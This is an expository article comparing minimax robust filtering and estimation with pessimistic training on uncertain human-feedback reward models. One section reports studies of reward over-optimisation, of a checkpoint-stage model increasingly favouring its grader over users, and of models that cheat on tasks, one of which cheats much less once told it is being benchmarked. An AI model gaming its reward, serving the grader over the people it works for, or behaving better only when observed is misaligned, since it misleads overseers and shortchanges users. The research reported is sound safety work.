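# Minimax robust optimisation over uncertain reward models: can worst-case design choose an AI's training objective?

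## Training on a reward that is only estimated

Minimax robust optimisation is a way of choosing a design when the designer does not know which of several possible conditions it will meet. The designer lists the conditions, works out how each candidate design would perform in its worst one, and chooses the candidate whose worst result is least bad. Engineers use the method to build filters for signals whose statistics they know only roughly. Some AI researchers want to use it in training, where they know the reward only roughly. The reward is the score that training raises, and developers often estimate it from human judgements of an AI's answers.

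### Estimating a hidden signal

A sensor measures a temperature X that nobody can observe directly and adds noise Z, so the reading is Y = X + Z. An estimator is a rule that turns the reading into a guess at X. The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy is mean squared error, the average over many readings of the squared difference between the guess and X.

Taking the reading at face value is seldom the best rule. If the noise averages zero, and X and Z follow independent normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the rule with the smallest mean squared error starts from the average temperature and moves towards the reading by a fraction

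w = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var, the variance, measures spread. Let the temperature have variance 4 and the noise variance 1. Then w is 0.8, and a reading five degrees above average yields a guess of four degrees above. Swap the two variances and the same reading yields a guess of one degree above. The best estimator therefore depends on statistics that a single reading does not reveal.

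Assuming the wrong variances makes the estimate much less accurate. For any fraction w, the mean squared error is (1 − w)² Var(X) + w² Var(Z). The right fraction gives an error of 0.8 in either case, and the wrong one gives 2.6. Where the noise has the larger variance, an engineer with the wrong fraction would do better to ignore the sensor and always guess the average, which gives an error of 1. An engineer who cannot tell which case holds can set w to 0.5, which gives an error of 1.25 in both cases. No other fraction has a smaller worst-case error, so 0.5 is the minimax choice for the uncertainty set made up of these two pairs of variances. Richer sets need more theory, much of it about the least favourable member, the one whose own best estimator has the largest error.

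### From ratings to a reward model

Training from human feedback has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians. In the first, developers take a language model that has already learned to continue text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. The result is the reference policy. A policy is the AI's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

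The developers then collect ratings by drawing two responses to the same prompt and having a rater pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. When asked who was president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

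People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, but a comparison carries no number and the last stage of training needs one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies it. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Developers fit a reward model by searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single score.

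In the last stage the developers adjust the policy so as to maximise

average fitted reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The number τ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. The exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/τ), where r is its fitted reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. A point of error in the fitted reward changes the probabilities as much as a point of real quality, which is why the penalty is needed. Some theorists interpret the penalty as a hidden adversary who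 tampers with the reward.

### Why the fitted reward is imprecise

The fitted reward has several sources of error, one of which is noise in the raters' choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a rater. When they drew its choices at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, instead of always picking the higher-scoring option, 33.6% of 300,000 choices went to the lower-scoring one.

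Raters also differ from one another. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the standard model fits a single reward function to all of them. Liu and colleagues point out that statisticians must first decide whether to estimate an average person's reward, a subgroup's, or some compromise.

A third gap would remain even if all raters were identical and gave unlimited ratings. The formula contains only differences in reward, so adding the same number to every reward changes no probability, and no number of ratings can determine the zero point. More generally, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the prompt and response (4,096 of them in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters). If some combination of weights gives both responses the same score in every pair, adding it to the reward's weights doesn't affect the recorded choices, so the data can't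 determine how much of it the reward contains.

For the combinations that the data do constrain, ordinary statistics applies. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the fitted weights are roughly normally distributed around the true ones, with a spread the developer can calculate. Like the variances in the sensor example, the reward is a parameter that evidence narrows to a region but not to a single point.

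### What optimisation does to the error

A reward estimate that is accurate on average can still be a bad target for optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised each smaller model's score, the proxy reward, using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

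The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. This last stage is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning R(d) = d(α − β log d), where α and β depend on the reward model. On the first curve the peak lies at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues wrote down the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller β and so declined later. A KL penalty in their set-up acted like stopping early: it bought no extra gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

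Sensor-like noise cannot produce such a curve. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the shrinkage formula above would apply, and the expected gold reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and a reward model that has learned this will keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. This is a problem for a robust designer because the damaging errors occur where there are the fewest ratings for estimating how large they might be.

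Methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of a gold reward.

More ratings help, but slowly. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, where the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from one normal distribution, no policy can gain more than

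σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, only more comparisons can raise the ceiling, and they raise it as the square root of a logarithm. They tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range √(log M) grows by about 40%, for 500 times the data. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), though the larger ones favour the square root. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fits badly everywhere. A developer who hopes to collect enough ratings for the uncertainty to stop mattering will wait a long time.

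Errors in the reward still affect recent models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the frequent goblin and gremlin metaphors in GPT-5 models to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures over answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt.

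A more serious possibility than harmless goblins is that a model learns to represent the grader and act on what it expects the grader to reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model and cautioned against extrapolating to stronger ones. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this tendency in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a coding style that the user or developer disliked, and in the other's, the preferences were reversed. The difference between the two copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. The gap in the grader's favour tended to widen as training went on, while the gap for pairings without the grader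 stayed comparatively flat and near zero.

These were unfinished checkpoints, and finished models seem to be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On another benchmark of cheating, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average rate of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one test environment, adding a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it is still a reason not to treat a low score as proof that the problem is gone.

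### The two problems side by side

The proposal to borrow minimax design rests on the following correspondence.

| | Estimating a signal | Training on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer does not know | the signal's statistics | the parameters of the true reward |
| What the designer chooses | an estimator | a policy |
| What a poor choice costs | mean squared error | lost true reward |
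| Uncertainty set | the plausible statistics | the plausible reward functions |
| Minimax choice | the estimator with the smallest worst-case error | the policy with the highest worst-case value |

A policy's worst-case value is the lowest expected reward it gets from any reward function in the set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes training as a problem in which the developer must commit to one policy before learning which plausible reward function will apply when the policy is used.

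The analogy with estimation is inexact in two ways. First, changing the estimator doesn't affect the temperature or the noise, but changing the policy changes which responses appear, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. Second, everyone agrees that an estimator with a smaller squared error is better, so the uncertainty is about the source, whereas in training from ratings the uncertainty is about how to measure success.

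For the method to carry over, four premises have to hold.

1. The set contains the truth. The fraction 0.5 protects the engineer only if the real variances are among those on the list. Ratings can mislead in ways that no error bar around the fitted reward will cover, as when raters choose the response that merely appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main thing their experiment leaves out, since there the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

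2. Results are comparable across the members of the set. Suppose one plausible reward gives response x one point and response y none, and another gives the reverse. The policy with the best worst case picks each half the time. Now add ten points to both scores under the first reward. No rater's choice becomes any more or less likely, yet the second reward is now always the worst case, and the minimax policy always picks y. Squared error in degrees has no such loose zero point.

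3. The designer can solve the worst case for something trainable. A line of algebra settles the sensor problem. A language model's policy is a network whose parameters all prompts share, over a set of responses far too large to list, and Wang and colleagues note that some classical worst-case problems are computationally intractable even in simple static settings. Developers need either an algorithm that copes with the worst case during training or a single reward function that can stand in for the whole set.

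4. The price of caution is acceptable. With the fraction 0.5 the engineer accepts an error of 1.25 where full knowledge would have allowed 0.8. The price in training can be higher. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, a policy trained for worst-case value reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no such protection, reached 1.20. They were arguing for a rival criterion, and another uncertainty set might have cost less, but in this case the cautious policy did worse than the one that simply trusted the proxy.

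## Minimax robust estimation

### The Wiener filter and a wrong spectrum

The sensor example treats each reading on its own. Most signals, such as speech or a radar echo, extend over time, and a good estimator also uses the readings before and after each one. Engineers describe such a signal by its power spectrum Φ(ω), which gives its power at each frequency ω. The spectrum holds the same information as the correlation function, which measures how closely values a given time apart vary together.

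Suppose the signal and noise are uncorrelated and their statistics do not change over time. A linear filter multiplies each frequency in the readings by a gain H(ω), and its mean squared error is

(1/2π) ∫ [ |1 − H(ω)|² Φ_S(ω) + |H(ω)|² Φ_N(ω) ] dω,

where Φ_S is the signal's spectrum and Φ_N the noise's. This is the error formula from the sensor example, added up over frequencies, and the same shrinkage rule minimises it:

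H(ω) = Φ_S(ω) / (Φ_S(ω) + Φ_N(ω)).

The Wiener filter, which Norbert Wiener worked out in the 1940s, passes the frequencies where the signal is stronger than the noise and suppresses the rest.

The engineer has to supply both spectra, and a guess that fits every measurement can still do badly. Kassam and Poor (1984) give an example in *Robust Techniques for Signal Processing*, the standard survey of the field. The engineer assumes that both spectra are smooth curves, with the noise curve ten times as wide as the signal curve. But the engineer knows only the total power of each and the share below frequency 1, which is 50% for the signal and 6.3% for the noise. Kassam and Poor note that engineers often impose smooth formulas on data that determine only such shares.

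When signal and noise have equal power, the survey's formulas imply that the Wiener filter for the smooth curves should have an error of 0.29, as a share of the signal's power. But the error can reach 1.13 if the signal's remaining power lies at very high frequencies, which the filter almost blocks, and the noise's remaining power lies just above frequency 1, where the filter lets most of it through. Ignoring the readings and always guessing zero would give an error of 1. At every noise level that Kassam and Poor plotted, the filter's worst case was worse than trivial filtering, which passes everything when the signal is stronger and blocks everything when the noise is stronger.

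The minimax filter for this set has two gains, 0.89 below frequency 1 and 0.35 above it. Because the gain is constant within each band, the error depends only on the powers that the engineer has measured, and it is 0.38 for every pair of spectra that fits the measurements. This is 0.09 more than the Wiener filter's error if the smooth curves were right, but the Wiener filter's error can reach 1.13 if they were wrong.

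### Huber's formulation

Engineers proposed minimax filters in the 1950s. According to Kassam and Poor, this early work treated the worst case as a sensible target when nobody could know the conditions in advance, but did not examine how badly the usual optimum might fail. Statisticians studied that question, and Huber (1964, reprinted 1992) turned it into a minimax problem in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid.

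The task is to estimate a constant from many readings, each with its own independent noise. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the average of the readings is the best estimator. Huber assumed only that the noise density was

f = (1 − ε) × normal + ε × h,

where h could be any symmetric density. With ε at 0.1, about one reading in ten comes from an unknown source. The variance of the average (multiplied by the number of readings) is then 1 − ε plus ε times the variance of h, which has no upper limit. The median is much safer, since its variance cannot exceed π / 2(1 − ε)², or 1.9. But when the noise really is normal, the median's variance is 57% larger than the average's.

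Huber looked for the smallest worst-case variance among estimators that minimise a sum of penalties on the gaps between the readings and the estimate. Squared penalties give the average, and absolute penalties give the median. The minimax penalty is squared for small gaps and grows linearly beyond a cut-off, so a reading's pull on the estimate increases with distance only up to the cut-off. For ε = 0.1 the cut-off is about 1.1 standard deviations. Kassam and Poor give a worst-case variance of 1.5 for this estimator, and in clean normal data its variance is only about 9% higher than the average's.

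The same estimator is also the maximum-likelihood estimator for one density in the set, which is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. Readings from this density carry less information about the constant than readings from any other density in the set. Huber's minimax problem therefore reduces to two familiar problems, finding the least favourable density and designing the estimator as if that density were the true one.

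### Robust Wiener filters

Kassam and Lim applied this approach to the Wiener filter in 1977, for spectra known only to lie between two curves. *On Robust Wiener Filtering* (Poor, 1980) treated more general sets of spectra and showed that some of these filtering problems have the same least favourable members as robust hypothesis-testing problems that Huber had already solved. *Topics in Robust Statistical Signal Processing* (1982), Vastola's thesis, which Poor supervised, extended the theory to causal filters, which use only past and present readings. Vastola and Poor published this extension in 1984.

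The designer's set should reflect what the data can support. A band model contains every spectrum of a given total power that lies between a lower and an upper curve, such as the edges of a confidence band around an estimate. A p-point model, used in the example with the shares below frequency 1, fixes the power in each of several frequency ranges but not how that power is distributed within them. A contamination model, like Huber's, takes a nominal spectrum (the engineer's best guess) and replaces a fraction ε of its power with power at any frequencies.

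The robust filter for the contamination model is the nominal Wiener filter with its gain clipped from above and below. The upper limit protects against extra noise at frequencies where the engineer expected almost pure signal, and the lower limit keeps the filter from removing too much signal where the engineer expected almost pure noise.

How much this helps depends on the case. Vastola studied a signal and a noise with nominal bandwidths of 1 and 1,000, each with 10% contamination. His formulas give the following errors, again as shares of signal power.

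| Relative power | Filter | Error if the nominal spectra are right | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal equal to noise | Nominal Wiener | 0.032 | 0.228 |
| Signal equal to noise | Robust | 0.052 | 0.205 |
| Signal 100 times noise | Nominal Wiener | 0.003 | 0.086 |
| Signal 100 times noise | Robust | 0.0087 | 0.0094 |

When the signal and noise have equal power, the robust filter is a poor choice because it raises the nominal error by more than half to cut the worst-case error by a tenth. When the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, it cuts the worst-case error by a factor of nine. But leaving the readings unfiltered would give an error of 0.01, so most of that improvement comes from filtering very little. Vastola concluded that the choice in this kind of case depends on how sure the engineer is of the nominal spectra. In another case, a contaminated signal in white noise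 (noise with equal power at all frequencies), the nominal and robust filters performed almost identically.

A different set can leave the design unchanged. In *Robust Least-Squares Filtering With a Relative Entropy Constraint*, Levy and Nikoukhah used the set of all normal models within a fixed KL divergence of the nominal one. If the filter may use the whole record, past and future, the ordinary Wiener filter is already minimax for this set. The least favourable model enlarges only the part of the signal that cannot be estimated from the readings, which adds error that no filter can reduce. A causal filter does have to change. Calling a design worst-case therefore tells the reader little unless the shape of the set is also known.

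### The saddle point

Write e(Φ; H) for the error of filter H when the pair of signal and noise spectra is Φ. A saddle point is a pair of spectra Φ\* and a filter H\* such that

e(Φ; H\*) ≤ e(Φ\*; H\*) ≤ e(Φ\*; H)

for every Φ in the set and every filter H. By the right-hand inequality, no filter beats H\* when the spectra are Φ\*, so H\* is simply the Wiener filter for Φ\*. By the left-hand one, H\* does no worse on any other member, so e(Φ\*; H\*) is a guarantee. No rival can offer a better guarantee, because every rival has at least that error on Φ\*.

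This gives the designer a recipe. First find the spectra for which even the best filter has the largest error, which means maximising

(1/2π) ∫ Φ_S Φ_N / (Φ_S + Φ_N) dω

over the set. Then build the Wiener filter for them. Roughly speaking, the least favourable signal and noise are the two whose spectra have the most similar shapes, since a filter can separate them only by their differences.

The recipe can fail, as it does in the sensor example. The two pairs of variances are equally unfavourable, since each gives the same error under its own best fraction. But the minimax choice of 0.5 is not the best fraction for either pair, so there is no saddle point.

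The recipe gives the right answer once we add every mixture of the two members to the set. The halfway mixture has both variances equal to 2.5. Its best fraction is 0.5 and its error is 1.25, so it is the least favourable member. Adding the mixtures does not raise the worst-case error for any fixed fraction, because the error is then linear in the variances. A mixture's error is therefore the same mixture of the two original errors and cannot exceed the larger one.

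The same idea works in general. Suppose Φ\* is least favourable, H\* is its Wiener filter, and M is any other member of the set. Move a small fraction t of the way from Φ\* to M. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, the new spectra also belong to it, so the best achievable error there is no larger than at Φ\*. Refitting the filter to the new spectra would save very little, an amount of order t², because H\* already sits at the flat bottom of the error curve. To first order, then, the best achievable error changes by

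t × [e(M; H\*) − e(Φ\*; H\*)].

This cannot be positive, so M gives H\* no larger an error than Φ\* does, which is the left-hand inequality.

The argument needs a convex set of spectra, a convex set of filters, and an error that is linear in the spectra and convex in the filter. Vastola's theorem for causal filters also requires that the signal's power have an upper limit, and that either every noise spectrum or every signal spectrum in the set stay above some positive level at all frequencies. A little white noise in the receiver satisfies the second of these conditions.

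Linearity fails when the unknown is how the signal evolves from one moment to the next rather than how strong its components are. Kassam and Poor report that in one such problem, studied by Martin and Mintz in 1983, the minimax solution was a random choice among several filters. In that case, no single member of the set has an ordinary optimal filter that solves the minimax problem.

### Sets of priors

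In Bayesian terms, the signal's probability distribution is a prior, which describes what the engineer expects before seeing a reading. A set of possible signal spectra is then a set of priors, and the minimax filter is the Bayes-optimal filter for the least favourable prior in the set.

This view explains why robust Wiener filters are linear. A spectrum leaves most of a signal's distribution open, but a nonlinear estimator still can't improve the worst case, because the signal and noise may be normal with the least favourable spectra, and then no estimator beats the linear filter. The linear filter's error depends only on the spectra, so its guarantee holds for every distribution that has them. Kassam and Poor credit this result to Franke and Poor. Nonlinear estimators such as Huber's become useful when the designer also knows something about the shape of the distribution.

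A designer can also put a prior on the unknown parameter. The worst error over a set of variances equals the worst average error over all probability distributions on that set, since an average never exceeds the largest value and a distribution can put all its weight there. The set of distributions is convex even if the set of variances is not, and the average error is linear in the distribution. In the sensor example, the least favourable prior gives each of the two pairs of variances a probability of one half. Both variances then average 2.5, and the best fraction is again 0.5.

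The least favourable prior need not match what the engineer believes, and it changes with the task even when the engineer's information about the signal stays the same. If the task is to predict the next value of a signal observed without noise, the smallest achievable error is the exponential of the average logarithm of the spectrum. The least favourable spectrum is then the flattest in the set, because nobody can predict white noise. If the task is to filter the same signal from noise, the least favourable spectrum is the one that most resembles the noise.

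Prediction also has a neat minimax solution when the engineer knows the signal's power and its correlations at the first m time lags, but nothing about later lags. The robust predictor is a weighted sum of the last m values, with weights found by solving a standard set of linear equations. Older values get no weight because the engineer doesn't know how they correlate with the next value.

### An uncertain covariance

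Eldar and Merhav (2003), in *A Competitive Minimax Approach to Robust Estimation in Linear Models*, solved a finite version of the filtering problem in which the worst case is easy to find. The signal is now a list of numbers x with average zero, and the readings are

y = Ax + w,

where A is a known matrix and w is noise with a known covariance matrix C_w. Eldar and Merhav take C_w as known because noise often has a simple structure that engineers can estimate accurately. Estimating the signal's covariance matrix C to similar accuracy often takes more data than they have.

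A linear estimate Gy has mean squared error

Tr(G C_w G\*) + Tr(C (I − GA)\*(I − GA)),

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and the star marks the conjugate transpose. Only the second term depends on C, and it grows as C grows. More precisely, if C′ − C has no negative eigenvalues, replacing C with C′ changes the term by a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. So if the set has a largest member, that member is the worst case for every estimator at once.

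Their main set does have one. It fixes the eigenvectors of C (they must be those of A\*C_w⁻¹A, which is approximately true for a stationary signal that has passed through a filter) and allows the i-th eigenvalue to lie anywhere between l_i and u_i. The largest member has every eigenvalue at its upper limit. The minimax estimator is therefore the ordinary linear estimator for that covariance, which weights the i-th component by

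u_i / (u_i λ_i + 1),

where λ_i, the matching eigenvalue of A\*C_w⁻¹A, measures how clearly the readings show that component above the noise. For another set, which contains every covariance matrix within a distance ε of an estimate, the answer is to add ε to each eigenvalue of the estimate and proceed as usual. If A is also uncertain, Eldar and Merhav have no such formula, but they turn the problem into a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation that standard software solves efficiently.

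The lower limits l_i do not appear in the solution, and a scalar example shows what this costs. Let y = x + w, with noise variance 1 and a signal variance v anywhere from 0 to 8. The estimate gy has error

(1 − g)² v + g²,

which is never smaller at a higher v. The worst case is thus v = 8 for every gain, and minimising 8(1 − g)² + g² gives g = 8/9. An engineer who used the midpoint variance of 4 instead would choose g = 0.8.

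| True signal variance | Error with minimax gain 8/9 | Error with midpoint gain 0.8 | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The minimax gain guarantees an error of at most 0.89. But when there is no signal, it passes on most of the noise and has an error of 0.79, while always guessing zero would give no error. The midpoint gain has a lower error than the minimax gain whenever the true variance is below about 5.4. Learning that the variance was at least 7 would not change the minimax gain, because it depends only on the upper limit.

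Eldar and Merhav call the minimax approach overly conservative, and after a simulation in which it did worse than plugging in the estimated covariance, they recommend minimising worst-case regret instead. The minimax gain does minimise the worst-case error, so it is the right choice if errors above 0.9 would cause a failure and smaller errors would not. But for an engineer who cares about performance across the whole range, its guarantee covers the case where there is least to gain, since even the best estimator has an error of 0.89 there.

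### When to use it

Kassam and Poor recommend minimax design when the uncertainty is fairly limited, especially to protect a design that is optimal under nominal assumptions. They recommend an adaptive scheme, which learns about the conditions as it runs and adjusts itself, when there is enough time and data to learn and the uncertainty is so large that the minimax guarantee would be unacceptably poor. Adaptive schemes are usually more complex. The two approaches also combine well, because no scheme learns the conditions perfectly in a limited time and a minimax design can cover the remaining error.

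The scalar example meets the first condition for adapting, since a guarantee of 0.89 is barely better than the error of 1 from using each reading as the estimate. Whether it meets the second depends on how many readings the engineer has. The average of y², minus the noise variance, estimates v. If the readings are independent and normal, this estimate has a standard deviation of (v + 1)√(2/n) for n readings. With 200 readings and no signal, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the engineer would see that the gain should be close to zero. With a single reading, the engineer learns almost nothing about v and has to choose the gain based on the original range.

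Kassam and Poor mainly consider sets of whole functions, such as all spectra between two curves. When the unknown is a short list of numbers, minimax design still works, but so do other statistical methods for estimating parameters.

A worst-case design is easier to justify in these engineering problems partly because the uncertainty set can come from measurements. A bank of filters measures the power in each frequency range, and Eldar and Merhav suggest setting the width of each eigenvalue's range in proportion to the standard deviation of its estimate. A wider range then reflects weaker evidence and not just a more cautious designer, although someone still has to choose how many standard deviations to use.

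The errors also have known units, so an engineer can directly compare an error of 0.79 when there is no signal to an error of 0.89 when the signal is strong. Whether to give one case more weight is a separate decision about the consequences of error.

Finally, engineers can often check the result against a known signal. Nisar (2011), in *Minimax Robustness in Signal Processing for Communications*, designed a minimax estimator for a radio channel whose correlations are known only coarsely. The transmitter sends pilot symbols that are known in advance at the receiver, and comparing them with the received signal shows how the channel changed them. In simulations the true channel is also known, so an engineer can measure both worst-case and average error before building the receiver.

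## The set of plausible reward parameters and the worst-case value of a policy

### From comparisons to an ellipsoid

An engineer can build an uncertainty set from measured powers. A developer who trains on human ratings has only the raters' choices to work from. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ lists the features of response y to prompt x, and θ lists their weights. The Bradley-Terry probability for a comparison then depends only on θ · z, where z is the difference between the two responses' features, and fitting θ is a logistic regression on these differences.

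According to Liu and colleagues, a comparison adds P(1 − P) z zᵀ to the information about θ, where P is the probability that the rater picks the first response. A comparison therefore adds little if the choice is nearly certain or if the two responses have similar features. Let V be the sum of these terms over all comparisons. The plausible weights are those that satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ²,

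where θ̂ is the fitted value. This set is an ellipsoid. It is short in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and long where they differed little. The radius ρ is the number of standard errors that the designer allows for.

For example, suppose the reward depends only on a response's accuracy and length. Raters judge about 130 pairs of responses that have the same length but differ by one unit of accuracy, and about 100 pairs that are equally accurate but differ by 0.2 units of length. If the fitted weights are 1.0 for accuracy and 1.5 for length, their standard errors are about 0.2 and 1.0. The length weight is much less certain, mainly because the responses in the second set of pairs differ so little in length.

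The right radius depends on the number of features. With two features, an ellipsoid with a radius of about 2.4 contains the true weights 95% of the time. With 4,096, as in the Llama model mentioned earlier, the same coverage requires a radius of about 65. A radius of about 2 would be enough to check a single policy that the developer fixed in advance. But training searches every direction for a high score, so it can exploit an error in any of them.

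*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a version of this result that does not require a large number of comparisons. Its radius also grows with the square root of the number of features, and rises steeply with the largest reward difference allowed. The formula for the radius contains an unspecified constant, so in practice a developer still has to choose the radius.

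The set need not be an ellipsoid. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) keep every reward function that makes the recorded choices almost as probable as the best-fitting one does. This definition also works for rewards that are not linear in known features. Others use an ensemble of separately trained reward models, or all rewards that correlate well enough with the fitted one.

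### The worst case in closed form

Let g be the policy's average features minus those of a baseline policy. The policy's predicted gain over the baseline is θ̂ · g, and its lowest gain over the ellipsoid is

θ̂ · g − ρ √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g).

The formula follows from writing θ as θ̂ plus an error. Multiplying the error by V^(1/2) turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ρ, and the error's effect on the gain becomes the inner product of the rescaled error with V^(−1/2) g. The most harmful rescaled error points in the opposite direction to V^(−1/2) g and lowers the gain by ρ times that vector's length. This length is the square root in the formula, and it equals the standard error of the policy's predicted gain.

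In the example, one response adds a unit of accuracy to the baseline and another adds a unit of length. Their predicted gains are 1.0 and 1.5, and their uncertainties are 0.2 and 1.0. With a radius of 1, the worst-case gains are 0.8 and 0.5, so a cautious designer prefers the first response even though the second scores higher under the fitted reward.

The ranking depends on the radius. Below 0.625, the second response still ranks higher. Above 5, even the first falls below the baseline, which has a gain of zero by definition. If these weights were two of 4,096 and the developer insisted on the radius of 65, the developer would need about 170 times as many comparisons for the first response to count as an improvement. A smaller radius avoids the need for these extra comparisons, but the developer can then no longer claim 95% confidence that the set contains the true weights.

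A policy can also mix responses. If it gives the longer response 15% of the time and the more accurate one otherwise, its worst-case gain is 0.85, higher than for either response alone. Mixing helps because the two weights have independent errors, and no single point in the ellipsoid has both at their worst.

### When the fitted reward fails

Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of using the comparisons. The plain method chooses the policy with the highest fitted reward. The pessimistic method chooses the one with the highest worst-case gain. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the pessimistic policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

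2ρ × (uncertainty of the best policy's gain).

The proof takes three steps. First, no policy's worst-case gain exceeds its true gain. Second, the pessimistic policy's worst-case gain is at least as high as the best policy's, because the method picks the policy with the highest worst-case gain. Third, the best policy's worst-case gain is below its true gain by at most 2ρ times its uncertainty, because the fit may underestimate the gain by up to ρ times the uncertainty and the penalty subtracts the same amount again.

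The bound no longer depends on the uncertainty of any other policy. A response that raters have hardly seen may have a fitted reward that is far too high, but it also has a large penalty. If the data cover the best policy well, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also show that, up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee a faster rate over all problems of this kind.

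The plain method has no such guarantee, which they show with an example of four responses to one prompt. In this example, the true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one, with response 2 |
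| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison gives information about the first feature, and the rater has a 27% chance of picking the worse response. If that happens, the fit gives this feature a positive weight, so the plain method chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least one point. Its average loss stays above 0.1 no matter how often raters compare responses 1 and 2.

The pessimistic method, with response 3 as its baseline, does much better. It avoids responses 1 and 2 because their gains depend on the uncertain first weight. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in the second feature, just as response 1 differs from response 2, so the many comparisons of 1 and 2 also measure the gain from 3 to 4, although no rater has seen response 4. The method's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

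This illustrates the theorem's coverage condition. The compared responses must differ in the direction that leads from the baseline to the best policy, but they need not include the best response. This condition is weaker than requiring good data everywhere, though a developer cannot check it without knowing the best policy. If the data do not cover the best policy, the same bound applies to any policy they do cover. The argument also relies on the features being right. If the second feature were worth something different without the first, the comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would give no information about response 4.

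Coverage is harder to achieve when raters judge whole sequences of actions instead of single responses. Suppose a good policy takes each action at most twice as often as the policy that generated the data. Over 20 steps, it may then produce some sequences about a million times as often. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each step is not enough in general, because the raters never score the steps separately.

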